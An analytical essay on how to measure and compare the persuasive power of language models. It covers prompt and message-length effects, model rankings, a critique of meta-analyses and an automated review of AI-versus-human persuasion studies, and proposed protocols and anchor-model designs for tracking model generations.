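Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt in 2025 and found no overall advantage over a plain request to persuade. In their first round, it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, measured as a share of people. In the second, it reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0. Claude and Grok did slightly better with the prompt in both rounds, but their first-round gains were less than 1 point, well within the margin of error. The evidence that the prompt hurt the GPT models is stronger than the evidence that it helped any of the others.

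This contradicts *Levers*, where two OpenAI models, the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, gained most from the prompt. Newer models may already use evidence without being told to, in which case the instruction could make them do less of the other things they do well. GPT-5 with the plain prompt often urged people to take a concrete step, such as contacting a representative, and opinion moved further in conversations where models did this, though that could be because models suggest a next step to people who are already being persuaded. Chen and colleagues covered only two American issues, compared with 707 British ones in *Levers*, so the choice of issues could also explain the different results.

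### An AI limited to human length and speed

In their experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the role of quantity more directly by constraining the AI's messages. The constrained messages averaged 51 words instead of 294 and arrived after about 92 seconds, close to the debaters' figures before coaching.

Models didn't reliably obey an instruction about length, so the researchers reset the target daily. If $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average length, $\bar{M}_t$ the model's average so far and $p_t$ the share of the data already collected, the next target is

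$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

For example, a model that had averaged 60 words halfway through would get a target of $(51 - 0.5 \times 60)/0.5 = 42$ words. This adjustment matches the overall average length, but individual messages can be longer or shorter than a debater's.

With the limits, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of feeling understood or enjoying the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes largely from delivering more information.

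The researchers randomly assigned the limits, so the experiment is strong evidence that length and speed together produce the advantage, but it can't separate their effects. People waited a minute and a half for each reply from the limited AI, and waiting may reduce persuasion whatever the message contains.

The number of claims alone doesn't explain the tie either. Coaching raised the number of claims debaters made by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made between 4 and 5 after coaching. The constrained AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims or used their other words better. They also wrote slightly more, since coaching had lengthened their messages to about 61 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared humans and AI at equal numbers of claims, with the constrained AI included, humans were 1.4 points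 more persuasive (−0.1 to 3.0), which is weak evidence that a human's claim is more persuasive than an AI's.

### Is length a capability or a confound?

Message length is part of an AI's capability if the question is what the AI will do when people use it. A campaign has no reason to limit its chatbot to 51 words or to make voters wait. Humans can't write 294 relevant words in under a second, and a test that removes this ability would understate what the AI can do. For this purpose, the relevant advantage over the coached debaters is 4.1 points.

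Message length is a confound when testing whether AI argues better than people do. The AI wrote nearly five times as many words per message as the coached debaters. When its messages were about as long as theirs and no faster, its advantage disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, though a small difference in either direction remains possible.

The distinction also matters when comparing AI models. A developer can make a model wordier through post-training, and a user can do so with a single instruction. If a new model persuades better only because its replies are longer, the improvement is real for its users, but the older model might match it if told to write more. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, chatbots wrote a median of 614 words per conversation in August 2025 and 757 in November, when most of the models were newer. Every model in the 24-model experiment had instructions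 to write about 200 words, so the estimated effect of model size leaves out most of any gain from length, whereas the estimate in *Levers* includes it.

Correcting for length after the experiment would not properly answer either question. Interested participants talk for longer, so long conversations may be persuasive partly because of who has them. Researchers have to set the length in advance, ideally running each model both with and without a limit.

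### Newer models

Chen and colleagues estimate effects separately for seven models from four developers. Both rounds covered the same two policies. Each effect is the share of people who took the AI's side minus the corresponding share in a placebo group.

| Model | Round | Immigration policy | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 22.4 ± 2.7 | 15.9 ± 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August 2025 | 20.9 ± 2.5 | 14.1 ± 2.4 |
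| GPT-4.1 | August 2025 | 19.0 ± 2.5 | 11.7 ± 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 18.8 ± 2.5 | 12.7 ± 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 19.3 ± 23.7 | 16.7 ± 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 15.8 ± 13.1 | 14.5 ± 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 15.2 ± 19.6 | 13.6 ± 2.7 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 12.0 ± 13.9 | 10.7 ± 2.7 |

The huge margins for immigration in November reflect how the results were pooled and don't mean that the effects were poorly measured. In that round, models argued for the policy with its opponents and against it with its supporters, and the pooling method treats these as two examples from a wider range of tasks. With only two examples, the standard error is about half the difference between their effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5's margin of ±23.7 therefore implies that its effects in the two directions were about 24 points apart. That gap is a reason to doubt that the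 estimate of 19.3 would apply to another task, but it is little help in judging whether Claude beat Grok on the same one.

On the minimum wage, where the two directions gave similar results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 6.0 points ahead of Grok 4 (margin about ±4). In August, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.4 points ahead of Grok 4 across both policies (margin about ±2.5). The gap between Claude and Grok is therefore probably real, but GPT and Gemini are too close together to rank. Hackenburg and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 4.6 consistently performed best among the AI systems in their experiments on attitudes.

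The ranking depends on the prompt, however. GPT-5 had the largest estimated effect in November with the plain prompt, 20.4 points compared with 17.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it came last with the information prompt. A table with one number per model averages over the prompts the researchers chose.

### Size, product generation and calendar year

Only the comparison of open models with the same post-training supports a claim about size. It indicates that a tenfold increase in compute adds somewhat less than 2 points to a conversation's persuasive effect, at least up to the size of Llama-3.1-405B. The estimates for newer commercial models can't extend that claim, because Chen and colleagues don't know those models' sizes.

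Testing a claim about product generations requires a different design, in which a single experiment randomly assigns participants to the old or the new product. The comparison of the two GPT-4o releases and Anthropic's comparison of Claude generations both do this. Neither shows which change to the product made it more persuasive, but a regulator or a user may not need to know that.

Results from different dates support neither claim by themselves, because the measured effect of the same model can change between dates. Chen and colleagues ran two rounds about three months apart. On the minimum wage, Claude's effect rose from 15.9 points with Sonnet 4 to 16.7 with Sonnet 4.5, while the effect of Grok 4, which was in both rounds, fell from 12.7 to 10.7. Claude's effect therefore rose by 0.8 points, but its lead over Grok grew by 2.8, with a margin of error of about ±5.

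Even Claude's lead over an unchanged model, Grok, is hard to compare between August and November, because the task changed. In August, the models argued against a higher minimum wage with every participant. In November, they argued against whatever the participant already believed. Across both policies in November, Claude led Grok by 9.3 points when arguing in favour and by 3.9 when arguing against. Claude's lead on the minimum wage could therefore have grown simply because the task now included arguing in favour. A study from 2024 and one from 2026 may differ in issues, participants, prompts, baseline and reply length, as well as in the model.

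## Pooling the studies in a meta-analysis

Meta-analysis is the usual way to combine experiments that differ in so many respects. It averages their results, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and estimates how much the true effect varies between experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Lukas Hölbling, Sebastian Maier and Stefan Feuerriegel, December 2025) is the main example for language models. It pooled 12 comparisons of AI with human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was practically zero, at 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.048 to 0.093).

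### How random-effects pooling works

The first step is to compute Hedges' $g$ for each comparison. Here a positive value means that the AI was more persuasive than the human. None of the seven studies reported a standardized effect, so Hölbling and colleagues calculated each one from means, standard deviations or test statistics. Each $g_i$ has a sampling variance that depends mostly on the number of people in the AI group ($n_A$) and the human group ($n_H$):

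$$v_i \approx \frac{n_A+n_H}{n_A n_H} + \frac{g_i^2}{2(n_A+n_H)}$$

With equal groups and a small $g$, the sampling variance of $g$ is about 4 divided by the total number of people. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.115 for the smallest comparisons in the review, with 300 people each, and 0.030 for the largest, with 4,511 people.

If every study measured the same true effect, the best weights would be $1/v_i$. A random-effects model assumes instead that the true effects differ, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$ (tau):

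$$g_i = \mu + u_i + e_i, \qquad \text{Var}(u_i)=\tau^2, \qquad \text{Var}(e_i)=v_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the real departure of study $i$ from the mean, and $e_i$ is chance. The weights, the pooled estimate and its standard error are then

$$w_i = \frac{1}{v_i+\tau^2}, \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{\sum w_i g_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}}$$

Adding $\tau^2$ makes the weights more equal, because even a very large experiment measures only one setting. With a $\tau$ of 0.10, the 4,511-person comparison gets 12% of the weight and a 300-person comparison gets 5.5%. The three largest comparisons have 72% of the participants but get 36% of the weight.

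To estimate tau, the reviewer checks whether the results are more scattered than chance would make them. A common measure of scatter is

$$Q = \sum \frac{(g_i-\bar g)^2}{v_i}$$

where $\bar g$ is the average weighted by $1/v_i$. If all 12 true effects were equal, $Q$ would average 11. I² expresses the excess as a share of the total variation:

$$I^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\tilde v}$$

where $\tilde v$ is a typical sampling variance. In the review, I² was 76%, which corresponds to a $Q$ of about 46.

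I² rises with sample size, so it can be high even when the true effects don't vary much. For the same variation in true effects (tau = 0.10), I² is 43% if every study has 300 people and 91% if every study has 4,000. Readers who want to know how different the next result might be need tau, which is in the same units as $g$.

### The prediction interval

Hölbling and colleagues emphasise I² rather than tau, but the sample sizes in their table are enough to work tau out. With equal groups in each comparison, $\tilde v$ is 0.0031, so

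$$\tau^2 = \tilde v\,\frac{I^2}{1-I^2} = 0.0031 \times \frac{0.76}{0.24} \approx 0.0098$$

and tau is about 0.10. This value also implies a standard error of 0.036 for the pooled estimate, the same as the published confidence interval implies, so the approximation is a good one.

The prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect of a new, comparable study should fall. It combines the variation between studies with the uncertainty about the average:

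$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\tau^2+\text{SE}^2} \approx 0.02 \pm 2.23\sqrt{0.0098+0.0013}$$

Here $k$ is the number of estimates and $t_{k-2}$ is the usual multiplier for small samples. The interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.26, or from −0.23 to 0.28 if all 12 estimates get equal weight. It is more than three times as wide as the confidence interval, which covers only the average.

A finding of no average difference is therefore compatible with large differences in particular settings. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the AI would lead by more than 0.1 standard deviations in about 22% of comparable studies and trail by more than 0.1 in about 11%. Twelve estimates are also too few to estimate tau precisely. Its 95% interval is roughly 0.07 to 0.14, and if tau were 0.14, the prediction interval would run from −0.30 to 0.35.

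Assuming a standard deviation of 25 points, the AI's later 4.6-point lead over elite debaters would be a $g$ of 0.18, which is inside the original interval. Its 8.2-point lead over random laypeople would be a $g$ of 0.33, which is outside. But those experiments used much newer models, so they may not be comparable to the original studies in the way the interval requires.

The pooled estimate compares AI with humans, so it doesn't show how persuasive AI is compared with no persuasion. One of the seven studies had a control group who read neutral text, according to Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, but a review comparing AI with humans doesn't need that group.

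### Which comparisons went in

Hölbling and colleagues searched five databases for titles that contained both a form of the word "persuasion" and a term such as "LLM", "AI" or "GPT". They found 112 different records and read 49 in full. They excluded 38 because of their methods, usually for lack of a valid comparison between AI and humans, and four more because the papers lacked the necessary statistics and the authors didn't supply enough of them.

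A search by title is quick but can miss relevant studies. In their 24-model experiment on single messages, Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read messages written by human researchers. The experiment had more participants than the review's seven studies combined but is not among them. The title of its published version includes "language model" but none of the search terms for AI. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* compared GPT-4 with human partners, but its title has no word for persuasion.

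The search ended on 22 May 2025, so the newest model in the review is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Adding one recent experiment, however large, would not change the average much, because no study's weight can exceed $1/\tau^2$, which is about 102 here, and the existing weights add up to about 782. If a perfectly precise new study found an AI lead of 0.25, the average would rise only from 0.02 to 0.05. This is reasonable for describing all past studies, but it means a pooled average changes slowly as models improve and may not reflect what current ones can do.

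The seven studies also measured different outcomes. Of the 12 estimates, one concerns behaviour in the paid quiz, one concerns intentions, eight concern attitudes or agreement, and two concern how effective people thought a message was. To avoid counting an experiment several times, Hölbling and colleagues chose one outcome from each, preferring behaviour and intentions over ratings of the message. This rule is sensible, but the choice of outcome can determine whether an estimate favours the model or the human. Quiz takers followed Claude more often than a human. However, averaged over truthful and deceptive persuasion, they answered 68.8% of questions correctly with Claude and 70.2% with a human, so an estimate based on accuracy would have favoured the human.

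Mixing outcomes can be misleading if a persuader's lead differs between them. The petition experiments suggest that it might, since effects on support and on signing were almost uncorrelated across strategies. To put their own result in context, Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed only randomised experiments that had measured petition signing, which made their review narrower but its results more comparable.

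Even with the rule of one outcome per experiment, the 12 estimates aren't all independent. The two for GPT-4 in online debates, with and without personal information, come from a single experiment by Salvi and colleagues. If both used the same human debates for comparison, an unusually unpersuasive group of humans would raise both estimates. With 150 people in each group, the errors in the two estimates would correlate at 0.5, and the standard error of the estimates' average would be 22% larger than in the meta-analysis model, which treats them as independent.

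### Tests for missing studies

If researchers publish small studies only when the results are striking, the small studies that reviewers can find will have larger effects than the big ones. Egger's test looks for this by regressing the effects on their standard errors:

$$g_i = a + b\,\text{SE}_i + \text{error}_i$$

A slope $b$ different from zero means that effect sizes differ between small and large studies. In the review, the test for this was significant ($p = 0.018$). A second method, trim-and-fill, checks for gaps in the pattern of results where unpublished studies might belong, and it found none.

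The evidence seems too thin to support Hölbling and colleagues' conclusion that the risk of publication bias is low. Sample size is correlated with design in these studies. The two smallest comparisons are the GPT-4 debates, one of which gave the AI personal information about its opponent. Small studies could have larger effects because of what the AI did in them, because of selective publication, or both, and neither test can distinguish these explanations with 12 estimates.

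In another check, the researchers kept only peer-reviewed studies. The average of the nine remaining estimates, given in the preprint's appendix, was 0.046 (−0.052 to 0.145). This check excluded the three Claude estimates, which were also those for the newest models.

### Six coefficients for seven studies

An I² of 76% raises the question of what makes the results differ. Hölbling and colleagues tested three moderators: the model family, the subject area, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a static message. Taken one at a time, none had a significant effect. They then put all three into one regression, whose explanatory power is

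$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\tau^2_{\text{remaining}}}{\tau^2_{\text{original}}}$$

The model explained 82% of the between-study variance, reducing tau from about 0.10 to 0.04. The estimated effect was 0.49 lower for static messages than for conversations, and 0.24 lower for Claude than for GPT-4. The estimate for the GPT-3 family was 0.22 higher than for GPT-4, whereas in the simpler analysis it had been 0.06 lower.

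The table shows where these numbers come from. The last column lists the sum of the published coefficients for each study. For example, the sum for the GPT-4 debates is the intercept of 0.442 minus 0.221 for politics.

| Study | Model family | Format | Subject | Estimates | People | $g$ predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paid quiz | Claude | conversation | other | 1 | 708 | −0.07 |
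| chatbot against video and advertisements | Claude | conversation | politics | 2 | 8,411 | −0.02 |
| online debates | GPT-4 | conversation | politics | 2 | 600 | 0.22 |
| health stories | GPT-4 | static | health | 2 | 734 | −0.05 |
| propaganda articles | GPT-3 | static | other | 1 | 4,116 | −0.10 |
| vaccine appeals | GPT-3 | static | health | 2 | 1,245 | 0.17 |
| policy messages | GPT-3 | static | politics | 2 | 1,608 | −0.05 |

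No two studies in the table differ only in format. Every GPT-3 estimate comes from a static message, and every Claude estimate comes from a conversation. GPT-4 is the only model that appears in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its static messages were about health.

Each study also has its own combination of model, format and subject. Six coefficients are almost enough to give each of the seven studies a separate average, so the regression would explain most differences between them whatever the real cause. An $R^2$ of 82% mainly shows that two estimates from the same study tend to be similar.

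The advantage of GPT-3 over GPT-4 depends on just two rows, because only the vaccine appeals and the health stories share a format and a subject. The coefficient is the difference between them, $0.17 - (-0.05) = 0.22$. But participants rated how effective GPT-3's short vaccine appeals seemed, whereas the study of GPT-4's longer stories measured policy support and intentions. GPT-3 may have scored higher because its outcome measure was easier to do well on, or because the human-written messages it was compared with were weaker.

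The coefficient for static messages is even less direct. The statistical model compares GPT-4's health stories with its political debates, a difference of −0.27. To correct for the change of subject, it adds the difference between GPT-3's policy messages and its vaccine appeals, −0.22. Nearly half of the apparent advantage of conversation therefore comes from the two GPT-3 studies, which both used static messages.

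Some of the regression's predictions are implausible. The intercept is the predicted lead for GPT-4 in conversations about health, a combination that none of the studies tested. For a GPT-3 model in such conversations, the predicted lead is 0.66, far larger than any in the table. For the quiz, the regression predicts that Claude is slightly less persuasive than humans, although the quiz takers followed Claude more often. The logistic conversion turns Claude's 7.6-point lead into a $g$ of about 0.18. Either the regression fits this study badly, or the reviewers' estimate for it differs greatly from the original paper's result.

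Hölbling and colleagues warn that the model may be overfitted and ask readers to treat it with considerable caution. Changes between versions of the review support that warning. An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), also had 12 estimates, but from eight studies with 20,184 people. Its I² was 65%, with 14% remaining after the regression, compared with 76% and 36% in the later version. The December preprint reports seven static estimates in one passage and eight in another. The journal version reports seven in both, which matches the table of studies.

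Readers have still drawn conclusions from the moderators. Tadepalli attributes most of the variation to the model, format and topic, and writes that this is why newer studies with frontier models in live conversation find AI more persuasive than humans. The coefficient for conversation is consistent with this explanation, but the coefficients for models contradict it because the oldest model family ranks first and the newest last. Newer experiments are much better evidence that AI has become more persuasive than humans, because they randomly assigned people to current models or to humans.

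### The trend over time

Hölbling and colleagues also ran a cumulative meta-analysis, which adds the studies in order of year and recalculates the average effect each time. Studies from 2021 and 2022 found AI slightly less persuasive than humans. By 2025 the average had risen to about zero.

This trend could reflect newer study designs as well as better models, because the studies in the table moved both from GPT-3 to Claude and from static messages to conversations. Hölbling and colleagues make the same point and add that recent studies also used personalization. A cumulative average also responds slowly to change. If the first six of 12 equally weighted estimates averaged −0.05 and the last six 0.10, the final value would be 0.025, and a reader could easily miss that AI was more persuasive than humans in the later studies.

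Publication dates can further obscure which models are older. The experiments with GPT-3 policy messages took place in late 2022, according to Stanford Sociology, but the final paper came out in 2025. A reviewer who sorted studies by publication year would place results from some of the oldest models among the newest.

### Older AI and other baselines

A larger review, Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (2023), also found no overall difference. It pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people. The AI communicators included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. AI was less effective than humans at changing intentions, but about as effective at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour.

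The review appeared in August 2023, so most of its experiments must have used systems that predate ChatGPT. Its agreement with the later review is partly a coincidence, since a scripted assistant and Claude could each be as persuasive as the humans it was compared with, but for different reasons. The two reviews also have opposite results for conversation. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, Huang and Wang found that AI influenced behaviour more than humans did in one-way communication, such as newscasts, but not in two-way communication, such as live chats. This difference may arise because a robot can read the news well but converse poorly, whereas a modern language model can hold a conversation.

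*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (2025) pooled trials of chatbots for adolescents and young adults. It found that the chatbot groups did better on health behaviour by 0.11 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.19), based on nine outcomes from six trials. This is compatible with the 0.02 for AI against humans because it measures what a chatbot programme adds for the people who get it, and those programmes are often designed to support people who already want to change.

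### An automated review

Meta-analyses take so long that their results can be out of date when they are published. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) describe in *AUTOSYNTHESIS* a system of AI agents that searches for papers, reads them, extracts the statistics and pools the effects. In July 2026 they used it to study whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than human or other messages. The run took about half an hour and cost about $1.50.

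| | Hölbling and colleagues | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Estimates | 12 | 20 |
| Average $g$ | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 95% interval | −0.05 to 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.23 |
| I² | 76% | 88% |
| Approximate prediction interval | −0.21 to 0.26 | −0.24 to 0.53 |

Taherinezhad and colleagues regard the two averages as similar because they differ by only 0.12, within a tolerance of 0.20 that earlier work had used for reanalyses. That tolerance is too generous for this question, because an AI lead of 0.20, which is larger than the lead over elite debaters, would count as similar to no lead. The two reviews also support different conclusions, since one finds no significant difference and the other finds a clear advantage for AI.

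Part of the gap probably comes from double counting. The system's list of studies contains both *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* and *AI-Generated Messages Can Be Used to Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*. Each entry has three experiments, on a smoking ban, an assault weapons ban and a set of policies, with the same models and recruitment sites. They appear to be two versions of one paper. If so, six of the seven political estimates come from three experiments.

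The system also took several outcomes from the same people. Two samples of people who read vaccine appeals supply six estimates, and the two quiz experiments supply four. If $m$ estimates from the same people each have variance $v$ and correlate at $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{v}{m}\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)$$

When three outcomes correlate at 0.6, the true standard error is 48% larger than it would be for three independent samples. The 20 estimates come from about 11 samples if we count the duplicated paper once. If they contain only as much information as 11 independent estimates, the interval around the average widens to about 0.03–0.26.

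The choice of papers also affects the results. AutoSynthesis found five of the seven studies in the earlier review. It left out the large experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which chatbots and human material were about equally persuasive, and included a study of people's preferences for AI messages, which the earlier review's lead author judged irrelevant. As a result, the order of the models changed. Claude has the largest average lead in AutoSynthesis, 0.39, based on two outcomes of the quiz. Political topics also rank above health, the reverse of the earlier regression. With so few papers, the ranking of models mostly reflects differences between the papers that tested them.

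Cheap automated reviews could still help update good manual ones, which Taherinezhad and colleagues consider their most promising use. But in this case, working quickly did not make the evidence current. The search took place in July 2026, yet the newest models in the results are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3.

Researchers can handle several estimates from one study with a multilevel model, an established method that adds a second random term so that estimates from the same study share part of their departure from the average. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used such a model for 32 estimates from two experiments with 3,208 people. Because the AI was more persuasive on some issues than others, the analysis divided each effect of a warning by the opinion change in the unwarned group. Warnings reduced persuasion by 48%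 (37% to 60%). The analysis included every study the team had run on the question, so publication bias was not a concern. With only two experiments, though, the average opinion change without a warning was very uncertain, at 8.4 points (0.5 to 16.3).

### Pooling participants instead of studies

Reviewers can get more from the same experiments if they obtain each participant's answers rather than the published averages. They could then fit one model to everybody:

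$$Y_{is} = a_s + c_s X_{is} + \bigl(\mu + u_s + \gamma(X_{is}-\bar X_s)\bigr)T_{is} + e_{is}$$

$Y_{is}$ is the final rating of person $i$ in study $s$, $X_{is}$ is their first rating, and $\bar X_s$ is the average first rating in the study. $T_{is}$ is 1 for people who had an AI persuader and 0 for those who had a human. As before, $\mu$ is the average AI lead and $u_s$ is how far the lead in study $s$ departs from it.

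The new term, $\gamma$, measures how the AI's lead changes with prior opinion, using only comparisons between people in the same study. Published averages can't show this reliably. Suppose the AI leads by more among sceptics in every study, but the studies with the most sceptics used the weakest models. A regression on study averages could then make the AI's lead look smallest among sceptics.

With individual answers, reviewers could also divide every effect by the same kind of standard deviation, reweight the studies to a common mix of prior opinions, and account exactly for people who appear in two comparisons. They could repeat the analysis for each outcome instead of choosing one. Measuring each study's effect more precisely would help less. Even if all seven studies had measured their own effects perfectly, differences between the studies would leave the average with a standard error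 of $0.10/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.029, only a fifth smaller than the actual 0.036.

Hackenburg and colleagues pooled participants in this way across their three experiments with laypeople, debaters and coached debaters. Separate estimates for each study showed no meaningful heterogeneity, and allowing each study its own baseline level didn't change the conclusions. Because the three experiments used the same issues, rating scale and neutral chat, their similar results suggest that much of the variation in the wider literature comes from differences in design. The meta-regression on model size in the 24-model experiment is easier to interpret than the one on seven studies because every model was tested with the same design.

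Even with participant-level data from all seven studies, reviewers couldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the format without new experiments, because none of the studies tested conversations with GPT-3 or static messages by Claude.

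## Common protocols for comparing studies and model generations

Once the data are in, reviewers often can't separate a model's effect from that of the study's design. Researchers can avoid this problem by agreeing on a design beforehand. Evidence from psychology suggests that this would help. For *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein and colleagues had many teams use the same materials to test 28 published findings on 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. Only one of the 28 effects had a tau (the estimated spread of true effects across samples) above 0.20 standard deviations. For *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests* (2020), Landy and colleagues asked up to 15 teams to design their own tests of the same five hypotheses, then randomly assigned more than 15,000 people to the different versions. On four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced significant effects in opposite directions.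 Even the hypothesis with the narrowest range had estimates from −0.37 to 0.26 standard deviations. Random assignment rules out differences between participants as the cause, so the materials must have produced most of this spread.

### What to hold fixed and what to record

The table gives one possible protocol for political persuasion. The exact settings matter less than using the same ones each time.

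| Element | Possible setting | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| topics | the same 40 policy stances | give the new model easier issues |
| side the AI takes | random | favour a model that argues better for one side |
| questions | three items rated from 0 to 100 | make the same opinion look more or less movable |
| baseline | neutral chat with an archived model | raise or lower every effect |
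| turn limits | 2 to 10 turns | stop some conversations before opinion has settled |
| prompts | one plain, one asking for facts and evidence | suit one model better than another |
| follow-up | one week or three months, at random | confuse fading with a weaker effect |
| recruitment | same panel, quotas and writing test | change how persuadable the sample is |

The turn limit may affect the measured effect size. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue against people's views and asked for their opinion after each message. Of 84 people, 44 hardly changed their opinion. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on and then moved partway back, so an experiment that stopped after one or two turns might find a larger effect than one that ran for four. Asking for an opinion after every message could also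 change how people answer, so the protocol should fix both the number of turns and the number of ratings.

Researchers can't hold everything fixed, so they also need to record what the model did. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda for studying AI with the methods of social science, recommends publishing the exact model identifier, the test dates, the full prompts and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. The record should also include any use of a reasoning mode or web search, and the length and delay of each message. Length and delay matter because restricting message length and speed was enough to remove the AI's lead over coached debaters.

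Refusals can hide a change in persuasiveness. Suppose an old model always argues for its assigned side and moves people 10 points, while a new one refuses in 20% of conversations, where it has no effect, and moves people 12.5 points in the rest. Both models average 10 points. The average correctly describes the product as it stands, but someone who removed the new model's refusals would have a more persuasive system. Leaving out conversations with refusals is a poor way to estimate that system's effect, because a participant's messages can influence whether the model refuses. It is better to report the average over everyone assigned to the model, together with the refusal rate.

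Refusal rates also change between generations. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reruns a benchmark of how often models try to persuade people of harmful or conspiratorial claims, and reports that newer GPT and Claude models improved while Gemini got worse. The benchmark counts attempts and doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

Studies should report drop-out separately for each group. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on expert persuaders, between 3.5% and 5.0% of matched participants gave no final answer. In two of the four experiments, fewer people dropped out after talking with an AI than with a human. The researchers therefore calculated a lower bound on the AI's lead by assuming that the extra people who stayed were the most persuaded, and this bound was still above zero.

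### Old and new models in the same experiment

The strongest way to compare two models is to randomly assign people to one or the other in a single experiment. Both groups then come from the same panel in the same week, see the same news and answer the same questions. If the prompts are also the same, any difference in persuasion beyond chance comes from the models, including differences in how long their responses are or how often they refuse. Researchers need a control group only if they also want to measure how persuasive each model is.

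Such an experiment has to be large. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of final ratings left over after adjusting for first ratings, and each group has $n$ people, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{direct}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 20\sqrt{\frac{2}{1000}} \approx 0.9 \text{ points}$$

for a $\sigma$ of 20 points and 1,000 people per group. This is precise enough for a difference like the 3.5 points between the two versions of GPT-4o, which the experiment would detect about 97% of the time. It would detect a gain of 1.6 points, roughly what *Levers* associates with ten times the compute, only 43% of the time. Detecting that gain with 80% power takes about 2,500 people per group.

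Simulated participants are so far a poor substitute for real ones, though they would make samples of this size cheap. Moore and colleagues found that language models given ordinary instructions to play a participant didn't reproduce the way people change their beliefs. An AI judge scored how human the participants seemed, giving 81 out of 100 to a simulator that tracked a set of linked beliefs, 65 to an ordinary simulator and 80 to real people. The choice of simulator also changed the ranking of the persuading models, so a ranking from simulations could be a product of the simulator.

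If the developer has withdrawn the old model, researchers can't compare it directly with a new one. They can still reuse any static messages they saved, but not conversations, since new participants would write different things and need different replies. Old conversations are also difficult to share. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example transcripts but withheld the others, which often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. The best precaution is to test the old model alongside its successor before the developer withdraws the old one.

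### Linking two rounds through an anchor model

When old and new models never appear in the same round, a third model can connect them. This anchor model stays unchanged and takes part in both rounds:

$$\text{new} - \text{old} = (\text{new} - \text{anchor})_{\text{round 2}} + (\text{anchor} - \text{old})_{\text{round 1}}$$

Suppose the models have the following effects against a neutral chat, in points:

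| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| old | 9.0 | withdrawn |
| anchor | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| new | not yet released | 8.6 |

The new model scored 8.6 points in the second round, slightly below the old model's 9.0 in the first. But the anchor also fell from 10.0 to 8.0 between rounds, perhaps because the second sample was harder to persuade. Adjusted for the anchor's drop, the new model's gain over the old one is $(8.6 - 8.0) + (10.0 - 9.0) = 1.6$ points.

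The link relies on four group averages instead of two, so it is less precise:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{linked}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{4}{n}} = 20\sqrt{\frac{4}{1000}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

With 1,000 people per group, researchers would detect a true gain of 1.6 points only 24% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 5,000 people in each of the four groups, or a total of 20,000, compared with a total of 5,000 for the direct comparison.

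Keeping the same anchor for years is better than replacing it in every round, because the standard error between any two rounds stays at 1.3 points. If each round instead compares a new generation only with the one before it, the combined standard error over five successive comparisons is 2.0 points.

### How the link fails

The calculation assumes that the anchor's standing relative to the other models would be the same in both rounds. A silent update to the anchor breaks this assumption. If the developer makes the anchor 3.5 points more persuasive before round 2, its measured effect becomes 11.5 instead of 8.0, and the linked gain becomes $(8.6 - 11.5) + 1.0 = -1.9$ points, so the new model looks worse than the old one even though it is better.

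People's responses to the anchor can also change while the anchor itself stays the same, and software checks would not detect this. For example, many participants may have used the anchor for a year and recognise its phrasing. If this lowers the anchor's effect by another 2 points but doesn't change the new model's, the linked gain rises from 1.6 to 3.6.

A general drop in persuadability causes less error. If everyone in round 2 responded 20% less to every model, the new model would have moved the round 1 participants by $8.6/0.8 = 10.75$ points, a gain of 1.75 over the old one. The link gives an estimate of 1.6, which is close because the models have similar effects. For models with very different effects, multiplying ratios of effects would be more accurate than adding differences, provided that the drop is proportional.

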